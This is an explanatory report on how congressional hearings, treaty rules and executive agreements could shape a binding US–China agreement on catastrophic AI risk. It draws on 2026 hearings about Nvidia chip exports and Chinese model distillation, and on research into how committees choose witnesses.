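# Congressional hearings on international AI risk agreements and their influence on US policy

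## Congressional hearings and the ways the United States makes international agreements

On September 23, 2026, members of Congress held a session in the form of a committee hearing on whether the United States and China could make a binding, verifiable agreement to limit catastrophic AI risks, meaning mass harm from people misusing AI or losing control of it. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington the same week. They set up a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but agreed on no binding rules.

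IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* reported that the members had discussed an agreement that both governments could enforce. The White House fact sheet on the summit, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), promised an exchange of views on risks and benefits. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that Trump told reporters the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Neither the dialogue nor the channel needed a vote in Congress. An enforceable agreement very probably would, and its legal form would determine how many votes it needed and in which chamber.

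### What a hearing can and cannot do

A congressional hearing is a formal session of a committee or subcommittee at which witnesses testify for the record. *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, sorts hearings into four types. In a legislative hearing, a committee gathers information on a bill or on a subject it may later write a bill about. In an oversight hearing, it reviews how the executive branch carries out public policy. An investigative hearing usually concerns alleged wrongdoing by officials or private parties, and witnesses appear under subpoena and under oath more often than at other hearings. In a confirmation hearing, which only the Senate holds, a committee questions a president's nominee, and senators can use the occasion to press the nominee on policy.

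That list excludes treaty hearings, in which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee takes testimony on an agreement that the president has sent to the Senate for approval. No AI treaty is before the Senate, so members who want to discuss one must use another type of hearing or a shadow hearing, which a committee's minority party holds without the committee's official powers. The September session was a shadow hearing. The official types overlap in practice, and a hearing on a bill can easily become a review of the agency that would administer it.

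Hearings do not make law or bind anyone. A committee doesn't have to draft legislation from the testimony it hears, or act on the subject at all. It may also advance a bill without holding a hearing first, with a few exceptions such as the annual budget resolution. The Congressional Research Service regards the choice to hold a hearing as a sign that the committee thinks the subject is worth its time. Testimony has further effect only if someone uses it in a binding act, such as a statute, an appropriation or a condition on a treaty, or if it changes the mind of an official who negotiates.

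### Treaties and the Senate's conditions

In international law, a "treaty" is any binding agreement between states. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023) explains that in American usage the word covers only binding agreements that the president makes with the Senate's advice and consent.

The president's officials negotiate and sign the treaty. The Supreme Court has held that only the president has the power to negotiate. The president then submits the treaty to the Senate, where the Foreign Relations Committee can hold hearings and report a resolution of ratification, the text by which the Senate gives its consent. Two thirds of the senators present must vote for the resolution, or 67 if all 100 attend. This vote, though often called ratification, only permits the president to ratify the treaty, and the president may still decline. Governments ratify a treaty by exchanging their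 signed instruments of ratification or, if the treaty has many parties, by depositing them with an agreed custodian.

The treaty hearing therefore comes late, after the negotiators have settled the text. The framers of the Constitution may have intended otherwise. In August 1789 George Washington consulted the Senate in person about proposed treaties with Native American nations in the South, but observers reported that the experience frustrated him so much that he vowed never to do it again. Presidents soon stopped asking for the Senate's advice in advance. Mulligan cites some legal scholars who see the Senate's habit of attaching terms to its consent as partly a response to losing this early advisory role.

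Those terms come under several names:

- A **reservation** changes what the United States owes under the treaty, without necessarily changing the text. The other party has to accept it.
- An **understanding** sets out how the United States reads a provision, without altering it.
- A **declaration** gives the Senate's position on some matter that the treaty raises.
- A **condition** or proviso mostly concerns procedure. It may require the president to certify a fact, send reports or consult certain committees.

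The Senate has not always used these labels consistently, so a provision's wording matters more than its label. The president must accept the terms to ratify the treaty, whatever they are called. Senators can also demand a change to the treaty's text, which needs the other country's agreement. In 1795, they insisted on suspending an article of the Jay Treaty that let Britain restrict American trade with the British West Indies, and Britain ratified without objection. With an AI treaty, senators could require the president to certify that US intelligence agencies could detect a forbidden training run before the treaty took effect. Testimony on verification would be directly relevant to whether they asked for that condition.

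The House of Representatives does not vote on treaties, but it does vote on the laws and money that many treaties need. Some treaty provisions are "self-executing", meaning that US courts can enforce them without further legislation, while others have no such effect until Congress passes implementing legislation. Lower courts have held that a treaty cannot by itself spend federal money, and other lower courts have suggested that it cannot create crimes or raise taxes. Whether Congress must pass the laws that a treaty calls for is a long-standing dispute that no court has settled. Alexander Hamilton argued in 1796 that the House was obliged to fund the Jay Treaty. James Madison, then a member of the House, answered that a chamber without the freedom to refuse would be a mere instrument of another branch. If Congress does refuse, the United States remains bound under international law and may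 default on its obligations.

Domestic law would probably matter more for an AI treaty than it has for missile treaties. Governments own their missiles and can order them destroyed, but private companies own most of the leading American AI models and much of the hardware that trains them. A treaty requiring those companies to stop development or admit inspectors would need a domestic law with penalties to enforce it.

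### Agreements that bypass the two-thirds vote

Most American agreements never go through the treaty process. Commentators estimate that more than 90 percent of them are executive agreements, which bind the United States in international law without a two-thirds vote. Mulligan divides them by the source of the president's authority:

- In a **congressional-executive agreement**, Congress authorises the deal by ordinary legislation, either in advance or after signature. Both chambers vote, by simple majority, though in the Senate a bill usually needs 60 votes to end debate.
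- An **agreement made pursuant to a treaty** rests on authority in a treaty that the Senate has already approved.
- A **sole executive agreement** rests on the president's own constitutional powers, as did the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War.

The first of these has a precedent in arms control. In 1972 Congress passed a statute approving the SALT I Interim Agreement, which limited American and Soviet strategic weapons for five years while the two governments negotiated a permanent agreement.

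A political commitment, which Mulligan calls a non-binding instrument, creates no legal duty. Such commitments can still be important. One example is the Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which 35 states made undertakings on borders and human rights. The executive branch claims that it can make political commitments without Congress, and Congress has long disputed how far that power extends. Congress has mostly won access to information. Since September 2023, the secretary of state has had to send congressional leaders and the foreign affairs committees a monthly list of new agreements, with their texts. This requirement now also covers non-binding instruments that could have a significant effect on foreign policy. Officials must put oral agreements in writing to report them. The law exempts non-binding instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence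 agencies.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi, meeting in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, had agreed that humans should take part in any military decision made with AI and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. If the agreement is a political commitment made under military authorities, the exemption would appear to cover it, and members of Congress might learn its terms only by asking an official in a hearing.

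The executive branch initially chooses which form an agreement takes. State Department rules list eight factors to consider, including how far the agreement commits or endangers the nation as a whole, whether it can take effect without new legislation, past practice, and what Congress prefers. Courts have mostly avoided ruling on the choice. When opponents of the North American Free Trade Agreement argued that it should have gone to the Senate as a treaty, a federal appeals court called the matter a political question and declined to decide it. A senator who wants a treaty therefore has to win the argument politically, and can use hearings to make the case.

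### The range of AI agreements

Proposals for a US–China agreement on AI range from an emergency channel to a ban. The weakest is the incident channel from the September summit, which would let each government alert the other to a serious event. Common testing practices would go a little further. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for evaluating advanced models ahead of release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, sees room for work at this level, including on cybersecurity and on keeping AI out of terrorists' hands. She doubts that a coordinated slowdown or a "grand international agreement" is the right approach to China, as quoted in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*.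 In the same report, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment describes an approach that needs no agreement, in which each country reduces the risks separately because its own security requires it.

The next kind of agreement limits particular uses of AI. The November understanding on military decisions is one example, and a joint commitment to keep AI from helping anyone build biological or nuclear weapons would be another.

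Limits on training go further, since they restrict what a developer may build. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, argued for international monitoring in a September 20, 2026 interview, available as CBS News' *Transcript* (2026). He proposed checks at data centers to tell whether a model is being created (training) or is answering users (inference). He also wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement. By December he was describing five principles for a treaty: a global pause on recursive self-improvement, a global pause on artificial general intelligence (which he defined as AI that exceeds human capabilities), mandatory kill switches, mandatory audits and robust verification. He conceded, according to EdexLive's *US lawmaker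 Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI*, that a comprehensive treaty "will not happen tomorrow" under Trump. Another House Democrat, Yassamin Ansari, has called for a ban on superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans at essentially every cognitive task.

The legal forms in the table are inferences from past practice and from the State Department's factors.

| Agreement | Probable form | What Congress would have to do |
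|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Political commitment | Nothing |
| Shared testing standards | Political commitment, or an executive agreement if binding | Nothing while testing stays voluntary; probably a statute if it becomes compulsory |
| Limits on particular uses | Political commitment, or a treaty or congressional-executive agreement if binding on the military | Nothing for the first; a two-thirds Senate vote or a statute for the others |
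| Inspected limits on training | Treaty or congressional-executive agreement | Approve it, then pass laws to bind companies and pay for inspections |
| Ban on recursive self-improvement or superintelligence | Treaty or congressional-executive agreement | The same, with penalties for breach |

The president can make the agreements in the first two rows without Congress, though Congress can question officials and legislate in response. In the last two rows, a third of the Senate could block a treaty, and either chamber could block the implementing law. A president who wanted the strongest kind of agreement would therefore have to consider committees' views.

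Some scholars argue that a president may conclude a binding agreement without specific authority if existing law already lets the government carry it out, no statute has to change and Congress has not expressly objected. The Obama administration used similar reasoning when it joined the Paris Agreement on climate change. Critics reply that every agreement needs a basis in the Constitution, a ratified treaty or an act of Congress. An administration might use the scholars' argument to agree to a modest limit on AI training if it believed it already had the statutory powers to enforce one. Congress's silence would then help the president, because courts have counted congressional acquiescence in favour of some executive agreements.

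### The 1961 arms control statute

Congress has tried to prevent that kind of improvisation with weapons. A provision of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, now section 2573 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code, forbids action under that law "or any other Act" that would oblige the United States to reduce or limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner". It allows two exceptions, the treaty power and further legislation by Congress. Congress added the threshold of military significance in 1994; the earlier text covered any obligation to disarm or to limit forces. The Senate has since claimed more than the statute gives it, declaring when it consented to several arms control treaties, including the Chemical Weapons Convention, that it would consider militarily significant limits only as treaties. That would rule out the statutory route that Congress used for SALT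 I.

Section 2573 does not mention AI, so applying it to an AI agreement depends on how its words are interpreted. The easiest case is a binding promise to keep AI out of certain weapons or command decisions. That would limit the armed forces directly, leaving only the question of whether the limit was militarily significant. A cap on training runs at private companies fits badly, because a commercial model in a company's data center is not an armament in the ordinary sense. Section 2576 of the same act, on the information that agencies must supply for arms control policy, weakens the case further because it lists armaments separately from programs "involving technology with potential military application". Congress evidently could have included this wider category in section 2573 but did not.

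Calling the most capable AI models "armaments" stretches the word, unless the agreement also bound the Defense Department's own systems. As a matter of strategy, though, it is reasonable to argue that these models are a source of military power, and that a ban on building them would constrain the armed forces more than the loss of many conventional weapons.

The section's wording leaves two further gaps. It covers only acts that "obligate" the United States, so it seems not to cover a political commitment such as the November understanding, however much that commitment constrains commanders in practice. It also restricts only action "pursuant to" an act of Congress, whereas the text before 1994 read "any other law", so a president who relied on constitutional powers alone could claim that the section does not apply.

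## How a hearing is called, run and recorded

If a president signed an AI agreement without Congress and a senator thought section 2573 forbade it, the argument would probably start at a committee hearing. Several committees could claim jurisdiction, because no committee in either chamber is responsible for AI as a whole. Each approaches AI through a subject its chamber's rules already assign to it, such as treaties, export controls or the armed forces.

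### Which committee asks, and what it asks

The questions in the last column are inferences from the rest of each committee's work.

| Committee | Its claim on an AI agreement | The question it would tend to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Foreign Relations | Treaties and diplomacy | Should the Senate consent, and on what conditions? |
| House Foreign Affairs | Diplomacy, and export controls in the House | Would the deal loosen controls on chips? |
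| Armed Services (both chambers) | The military and its budget | What would US forces give up? |
| Intelligence (both chambers) | The intelligence agencies | Could the agencies detect cheating? |
| Senate Commerce; House Energy and Commerce | Technology companies and their markets | What would it cost American developers? |
| Judiciary (both chambers) | Criminal law, courts, intellectual property | What penalties could bind a company? |
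| Senate Banking | Export controls in the Senate | Does the Commerce Department enforce the controls? |
| Homeland Security (both chambers) | Cybersecurity and critical infrastructure | Would it make attacks on American networks less likely? |
| House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) | Competition with China | How would Beijing exploit it? |

The Select Committee can investigate and recommend policy, but it cannot send a bill to the House floor. It also expires at the end of each Congress unless the House renews it.

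In November 2026 several committees took up exports of AI chips to China by Nvidia, a chip designer. Three House chairmen wanted to ask about smuggling, hostile militaries' use of the chips and companies' interference in export-control policy, according to IANS's *House Republicans threaten former Nvidia chief executive Huang subpoena* (2026). The senior Democrats on the House and Senate tax committees opened their own inquiry and questioned whether the tariff arrangement behind the sales was legal. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on House Intelligence, argued that regular intelligence briefings made his committee "uniquely positioned" to ask how buyers might have evaded the controls, according to The New Republic's *Republicans Block Key Intelligence Leaders From Jensen Huang Hearing*.

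Committees would probably divide up an AI agreement in the same way. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee would start from the text and each side's obligations. The House Select Committee on the CCP would be more likely to start from China's conduct, judging by its official list, *Hearings*. As of November 11, 2026, the ten latest entries covered Taiwan, medicines, cars, mineral prices and scam networks, among other subjects. Only one had AI in its title, and that hearing was about theft. Witnesses at such a hearing can discuss a treaty if a member asks about one or if they stray from the announced topic.

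### From the chair's decision to the printed transcript

The chair decides whether to hold a hearing and picks its subject, title and date. The ranking member can propose one, but the chair can ignore the proposal, so a subject may go without a hearing for a whole two-year Congress. A change of party control can reverse this quickly. Gregory Meeks, who is in line to chair House Foreign Affairs in January, has promised public hearings on Nvidia with witnesses from the administration, according to CBS News' *House lawmakers release Jensen Huang transcript from interview with Nvidia CEO*.

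The rules of both chambers normally require a week's public notice of a hearing, but a committee can shorten this for good cause. Short notice mostly hurts the people who have to prepare, including witnesses and the minority's staff.

Most witnesses come by invitation. A committee can also issue a subpoena, a legal order to appear or hand over documents, but its rules determine who can sign one. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee about chip exports, then withdrew on December 1, 2026. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said he was "prepared to compel him", as reported in ABC News' *GOP Senate chair floats subpoena after Lutnick backs out of appearance* (2026). According to Inquisitr's *Tim Scott calls Lutnick's refusal to testify 'troubling and potentially telling'* (2026), Scott needed either the agreement of the ranking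 member, Elizabeth Warren, or a majority vote of the committee to issue a subpoena. About an hour after Scott's statement, a White House official said Lutnick would appear after all, according to Hindustan Times' *White House says Lutnick to testify before Congress on Nvidia*.

The threat of a subpoena worked quickly because Scott seemed likely to get the votes. A second Republican, John Kennedy, had already said he would vote for one. Enforcing a subpoena against an official who still refuses is much slower. It can involve a lawsuit, or a criminal referral to a Justice Department that answers to the same president as the official.

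The House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), the printed transcript of a September 17, 2025 subcommittee hearing on AI, shows the remaining steps. The chairwoman, Nancy Mace, and then the ranking member, Shontel Brown, gave opening statements. Mace then swore in the three witnesses, as that committee's rules require. Many committees skip the oath at routine hearings.

Witnesses submit written testimony before the hearing. They decide what it says and how long and technical it is, so a detailed account of how inspectors might verify a limit on AI training fits best there, though members may not read it closely. Mace assured the witnesses that members had read their statements, then asked them to speak for no more than five minutes. A light on the table turns yellow after four minutes and red after five. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation,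 had to cover AI agents, automated AI research, superintelligence and his advice to policymakers in that time.

The same time limit applies to questioning. House rules give every member who wants it five minutes before anyone takes a second turn, although a committee can set aside longer periods for chosen members or staff. Members can use their turn to question a witness or spend most of it on a speech. A witness who wants to avoid a subject can talk until the time runs out, and the next member may well change the topic. The chair decides whether there is time for another round. Members choose whether to attend. The transcript lists six of the subcommittee's ten members as present. Khanna and Ansari, who both sat on the subcommittee and have since called for limits on advanced AI, are not among them.

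After the hearing, members can send questions for the record. These suit technical matters, because a witness can consult colleagues and answer at length. However, a committee can do little if a voluntary witness replies late or vaguely, and the answers can be hard to find. Brown sent written questions to one witness, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution. The printed transcript omits them but lists them among documents that "may be available upon request". Mace had said the written statements would appear in full in the hearing record, but the printed volume only directs readers to an online repository.

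The Government Publishing Office prints the official transcript, often months after the hearing. House rules let speakers correct grammatical and technical errors, but not change the substance of what they said. Until the official transcript appears, people rely on video and unofficial versions. One such version, in Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), was generated by software and includes a warning to check passages against the recording.

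### The hearing of April 16, 2026

The Select Committee's one recent hearing on AI was "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". *Select Committee to Hold Hearing on China's Campaign* (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), a media advisory of April 10, listed the title, the room, a livestream and three witnesses: Kyle Chan of Brookings, Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator and Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute. The title presented China's theft of American AI as fact, which left the witnesses to explain how it was happening and what Congress should do about it.

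In his written testimony, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) focused first on distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of someone else's. He described Chinese companies opening fraudulent accounts, sending American models huge numbers of queries and training on the replies. Anthropic had reported more than 16 million such exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. He then discussed the theft of trade secrets and of model weights, the numbers that define a trained model and let anyone who has them run it.

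Some of Mahmood's evidence came from the committee's own files. He cited a February memo in which OpenAI told the committee that Chinese companies were engaged in distillation, and a report the committee had published exactly a year before the hearing, which found it "highly likely" that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used distillation unlawfully. He pointed to press reports as corroboration, but on this question the hearing mostly repeated the committee's earlier conclusion.

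Other parts of the testimony needed a challenge. Mahmood argued that distillation would explain why Chinese models stayed a steady few months behind American ones, and that independent innovation would be very unlikely to produce that pattern. Access to chips, published research and hiring could all contribute to a similar lag. When Khanna, the ranking member, asked whether distillation was the greatest threat, Chan and Alperovitch both brought up computing power, but five-minute turns leave little time to work out how much each cause matters.

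Khanna then raised a subject of his own, asking whether Congress should strengthen the Commerce Department's AI institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Mahmood recommended giving it $50 million to $100 million a year. Khanna, a Democrat who wanted safety regulation, thus got support for a larger federal testing body from a witness at a think tank aligned with Trump. Mahmood's reasons concerned competition with China, but any agreement on shared testing would need such a body.

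*Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing* (2026), from the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, came out the same day and quotes five Democrats and no Republicans. Brown spoke about manufacturing jobs in Cleveland, and Greg Stanton about chip packaging in the Phoenix area. André Carson asked whether China would take the same precautions as Anthropic if it built a model as powerful as Mythos, which Anthropic had withheld from the public because hackers could use it. Alperovitch answered that China requires its researchers to report software flaws to the government before publishing them. Jill Tokuda worried that the United States was giving up its role in international bodies that oversee AI, the closest anyone quoted came to discussing an agreement.

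The release is useful but unreliable as a record, so anyone quoting the hearing should check the video. For example, it quotes Alperovitch describing chips used "in this post-trading of distillation", almost certainly a mishearing of "post-training", the stage at which developers refine a model after its initial training.

### Briefings, interviews and the threat of a subpoena

The Nvidia inquiry took several other formats within a month. It concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. It also concerned Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Nvidia and Megaspeed deny wrongdoing, and China denies the espionage and smuggling allegations.

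The chairmen of House Foreign Affairs, the Select Committee and House Intelligence first asked Huang for a briefing on November 4, according to The Vanguard USA's *House Chairs Set Nov. 13 Deadline for Huang, Nvidia Counsel* (2026). In a closed briefing, members ask questions in private, usually without an oath or a published transcript. This suits classified subjects, such as how much American intelligence can see of Chinese data centers, but outsiders cannot check what anyone said.

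On November 12 the chairmen asked instead for a transcribed interview, a private session with a verbatim record. They gave Huang until 8 p.m. the next day to accept, "or a subpoena will be issued". The subpoena would have come from Foreign Affairs. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that Huang came on December 1 and answered questions under oath for nearly 12 hours. The only other people in the room were his staff and lawyers, the chairs and ranking members of Foreign Affairs and the Select Committee, and a lawyer from each committee.

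The House Intelligence Committee was absent because its chairman, Rick Crawford, had withdrawn it. A Republican spokesperson for the committee said this made the best use of limited time. CBS News' *Nvidia's Huang meets with top Democrat on House Intelligence Committee* (2026) reports that Himes objected and then met Huang separately, which annoyed Crawford.

A twelve-hour public hearing would be divided into about 140 five-minute turns, but in the interview the questioners could stay on one subject. According to Meeks, they learned that the White House had given Huang guidance on his testimony, and the committee obtained a copy of the memo. Huang also said that he had regularly deleted messages, including some exchanged with the president, and promised to preserve them from then on. He repeatedly named Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, as the person responsible for export compliance.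 The committees had scheduled Teter's interview for the next day.

The session established less about what Huang himself knew. He answered "I do not recall" or "I don't know" 260 times by the committees' count, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). The two chairmen accused him of "willful blindness". Dan Traficonte, who studies US–China technology competition at Northeastern University, thought Huang was being careful rather than disingenuous, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*.

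Jensen Huang's answers on smuggling did change. In May 2025 he said at a trade show in Taipei that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In a private interview under oath, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he said that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it, but he would not say whether he stood by his earlier claim. Two days later, at a public Senate Banking Committee hearing, he acknowledged that smugglers had taken Nvidia chips to China. His clearest admission came there, which counts against the idea that witnesses are franker in private. The oath may have made it riskier to repeat his denial in the interview, but it also gave him a reason to commit to as little as possible.

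The closed session also let the committees control the first account of what Jensen Huang had said. The Foreign Affairs majority published its summary within an hour of the session's end. The chairmen released the complete transcript on December 4, with excerpts they had chosen and a call for export-control legislation (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026). For the three days before that release, reporters had to rely mainly on Huang's prepared statement and members' descriptions.

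Subpoenas could matter as much for an AI agreement. Developers hold records of what they have trained and on which chips, and those records would help Congress judge whether inspectors could verify a limit. An executive who testifies by invitation does not have to bring these records unless Congress subpoenas them.

### What a shadow hearing lacks

If the chair will not take up a subject, the minority can hold a shadow hearing on it. The minority cannot subpoena witnesses, so a reluctant chief executive or cabinet secretary can stay away with few consequences. An oath taken at a shadow hearing would probably carry little legal weight.

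The committee does not enter the session in its official record either. The Select Committee's list of hearings goes up to September 16, 2026 and has no entry for the session on a US–China agreement held a week later. The organisers can publish a video or the witnesses' statements but have to preserve and circulate these themselves.

The majority's absence is probably a greater weakness than the missing transcript. Majority members usually stay away, so witnesses mostly take questions from people who already share their concerns. A witness who claims that satellites and chip records could expose a secret training run may never have to answer a member who doubts it, and the members whose votes a treaty would need don't hear the testimony.

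In return, the minority chooses the question. In April the Select Committee asked how China was taking American AI, but at the September session the minority could ask whether the two countries might agree to limit it. With fewer members present, each can question a witness for longer. A member can also submit statements from a shadow hearing at a later regular hearing, and they enter the official record if nobody objects. In January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers, their new chairs will be able to call the same witnesses to official hearings and subpoena the people who stayed away.

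## Who testifies and how witnesses are chosen

The new chairs will also control who testifies. Their staff look for candidates, often interview them, and send those chosen a formal letter giving the subject, the date and sometimes a limit on speaking time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), committees generally try to represent a range of views, but they may invite only people who agree with each other. Committees also choose the order in which witnesses speak. They may schedule an academic after a lobbyist to respond to the lobbyist's testimony, or give a celebrity a prominent place to attract the press.

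### How the parties divide the panel

The minority's share of witnesses depends on each committee's rules and habits. The House Committee on Rules' *Committee Hearings* (2011), a training guide for members, describes two common arrangements, in which the minority gets either a third of the witness places or one place on each panel. On a panel of three, a common size at AI hearings, both give the minority one witness. Committees differ on whether an administration official takes up a place.

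The minority also has a formal right to choose the witnesses for at least one day of a hearing, if most of its members on the committee ask before the hearing ends. The rule applies in both chambers, except on the Senate Appropriations Committee. Minorities rarely invoke it. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025) calls it a "backstop", since a chair who refuses the minority's witnesses risks having to hold another day of hearings. Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee used it in June 2005, when Congress was considering whether to renew the Patriot Act.

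Even when the minority calls its own witnesses, the chair can exclude testimony that strays from the announced subject. At a hearing on Chinese theft of American AI, for example, the minority could call a former treaty negotiator, but the chair could rule most of what the negotiator knew irrelevant. The committee also doesn't have to subpoena a minority witness who declines to come.

### Disclosure and false statements

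House rules require witnesses from outside government to file a "Truth in Testimony" disclosure. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) lists what goes into it:

- a curriculum vitae;
- federal grants and contracts from the past 36 months, and any grants, contracts or payments from foreign governments, if they relate to the hearing's subject;
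- any role as a director, officer, adviser or other fiduciary of an organisation with an interest in the subject.

Under the second item, witnesses must give the amounts and sources of money paid to them or to an organisation they represent. Committees should publish the forms a day before the testimony if practicable, and no later than a day after it. The Foreign Affairs Committee also asks about foreign money that a witness is still negotiating.

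The rule does not cover private money, so a think tank that depends on donations from an AI developer, or from a foundation worried about AI, does not have to report them. Nor does the rule apply in the Senate. In the House, the penalty is slight. The only one the Rules Committee's guide mentions is excluding the testimony from the printed record.

Compliance seems poor even on foreign money. Responsible Statecraft, a magazine of the Quincy Institute, which favours a less military foreign policy, examined the 378 non-governmental witnesses who appeared before House Foreign Affairs from 2021 to 2024. Of these, 137 came from think tanks, and 89 percent of the think-tank witnesses worked for organisations that took foreign government money. In a follow-up, Responsible Statecraft reported that over half of that group disclosed none. It also reported that another third of think-tank witnesses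 came from organisations that name no donors at all. These percentages can't all describe the same 137 people, so the 89 percent presumably leaves out the organisations that keep their donors secret. Some of the silence may also be legitimate, because a witness need only report money related to the hearing's subject. Outsiders have trouble checking, since, as POGO's *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table* points out, think tanks have no general duty to publish their funders. (POGO, the Project On Government Oversight, is a watchdog group.)

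A false statement at a congressional hearing can be a crime even if the witness is not under oath (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Perjury requires an oath, but both offences carry up to five years in prison. The false-statement law covers a committee's investigations and reviews, so it probably does not apply to a shadow hearing.

These penalties are most useful for facts a witness knows, such as whether a company has trained a certain model. They offer little protection against bad forecasts, because a witness who gives even odds that AI will automate AI research by 2028 can be badly wrong without lying.

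### Who supplies analysis, and when chairs want it

The best evidence on witness selection comes from *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023), by the political scientists Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You. They compiled a dataset of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings from 1960 to 2018 and sorted the witnesses by type of organisation. Officials of federal agencies were the largest group, at 25 percent. Corporations supplied about 9 percent, and think tanks and universities a little over 8 percent. About a fifth as many witnesses testify now as in the late 1970s, so each place on a panel matters more.

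They then asked which witnesses supply analytical information, meaning claims about a policy that evidence could disprove, rather than anecdotes and personal experience. There was too much testimony to read, so they counted words associated with reasoning and with seeking information in House transcripts from 1997 to 2016. Agency officials and researchers used the highest proportion of such words, and private citizens and religious representatives the lowest. The difference is real but small, with an official using about 32 more of the keywords than a citizen in an average testimony of 1,923 words. The method can't distinguish sound analysis from bad analysis that uses the same vocabulary, so it is better evidence of how witnesses talk than of how much anyone learns from them.

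When a House hearing has no bill attached, committees call a larger share of analytical witnesses, such as officials, researchers and corporations. Once there is a bill, they call more witnesses of more kinds, with larger shares from labor unions, trade associations and membership groups. Ban and colleagues think a chair without a bill has no position to defend and is freer to learn, while a chair with a bill wants to know who will support or oppose it. An expert on verification would therefore probably have the best chance of being invited, and of being heard with some curiosity, before a committee has settled on a text.

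Party control also affects who testifies. When the House majority and the president belong to different parties, agency officials' share of witnesses at legislative hearings falls by 2.6 percentage points. Researchers' share rises by about two points, which is more than a fifth of its usual level. The fall in officials occurs mainly on subjects the president emphasises. Government will be divided this way from January 2027, and Trump talks about AI constantly. If the past pattern holds, Democratic chairs writing an AI bill would call somewhat more witnesses from universities and think tanks. Oversight hearings differ because they are often held to question officials, as Meeks has promised to do on Nvidia.

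The third condition is whether a committee has the staff to find experts. Congress had its own scientific adviser, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), until a new Republican majority closed it in 1995. In 1988, OTA had published a study of whether seismic monitoring could verify limits on nuclear tests. Ban and colleagues compared the two House committees that had relied on OTA most, Energy and Commerce and the science committee, with the rest. After OTA closed, those two committees' share of witnesses from universities and think tanks fell at least 24 percent below its earlier average and stayed down. Two committees are a small sample for a causal conclusion, and committees also lost staff that year. Still, it is plausible that people who don't know a technical field will struggle to pick its best witnesses.

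Partisanship affects all three conditions, and the same scholars make it the central argument of their book, *Hearings on the Hill* (2024). It also affects how members question witnesses. Ban, Park and You report in the 2026 conference abstract for *Scientists in Congress* that members of both parties grandstand more when they question researchers, especially when the researchers come from think tanks or the subject is polarised. Republicans grandstand more than Democrats and engage less with the analysis, particularly when the witness is a university scholar.

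### Seven AI hearings, counted

The table covers seven official hearings on AI, from the first at which a leading laboratory's chief executive testified to one on loss of control in September 2026. It counts each appearance separately, so Sam Altman counts twice. Witnesses are categorized by their main post on the day they testified. A laboratory executive is a senior manager of a company whose main business is building advanced AI models, so IBM and Microsoft fall under "other companies". A China specialist must hold a post devoted to China. The arms control category is looser and would include anyone who has ever helped negotiate, inspect or verify an arms agreement.

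| Hearing | Witnesses | Count |
|---|---|---|
| May 16, 2023, Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Christina Montgomery (IBM), Gary Marcus (New York University) | 1 laboratory executive, 1 other company, 1 academic scientist |
| July 25, 2023, Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Yoshua Bengio (University of Montreal), Stuart Russell (Berkeley) | 1 laboratory executive, 2 academic scientists |
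| May 8, 2025, Senate Commerce | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Lisa Su (AMD), Michael Intrator (CoreWeave), Brad Smith (Microsoft) | 1 laboratory executive, 3 other companies |
| June 25, 2025, House Select Committee on the CCP | Jack Clark (Anthropic), Thomas Mahnken (Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments), Mark Beall (AI Policy Network) | 1 laboratory executive, 2 policy groups |
| September 17, 2025, House Oversight subcommittee | Samuel Hammond (Foundation for American Innovation), Nicol Turner Lee (Brookings), Kinsey Fabrizio (Consumer Technology Association) | 2 policy groups, 1 trade association |
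| April 16, 2026, House Select Committee on the CCP | Kyle Chan (Brookings), Dmitri Alperovitch (Silverado), Yusuf Mahmood (America First Policy Institute) | 1 China specialist, 2 policy groups |
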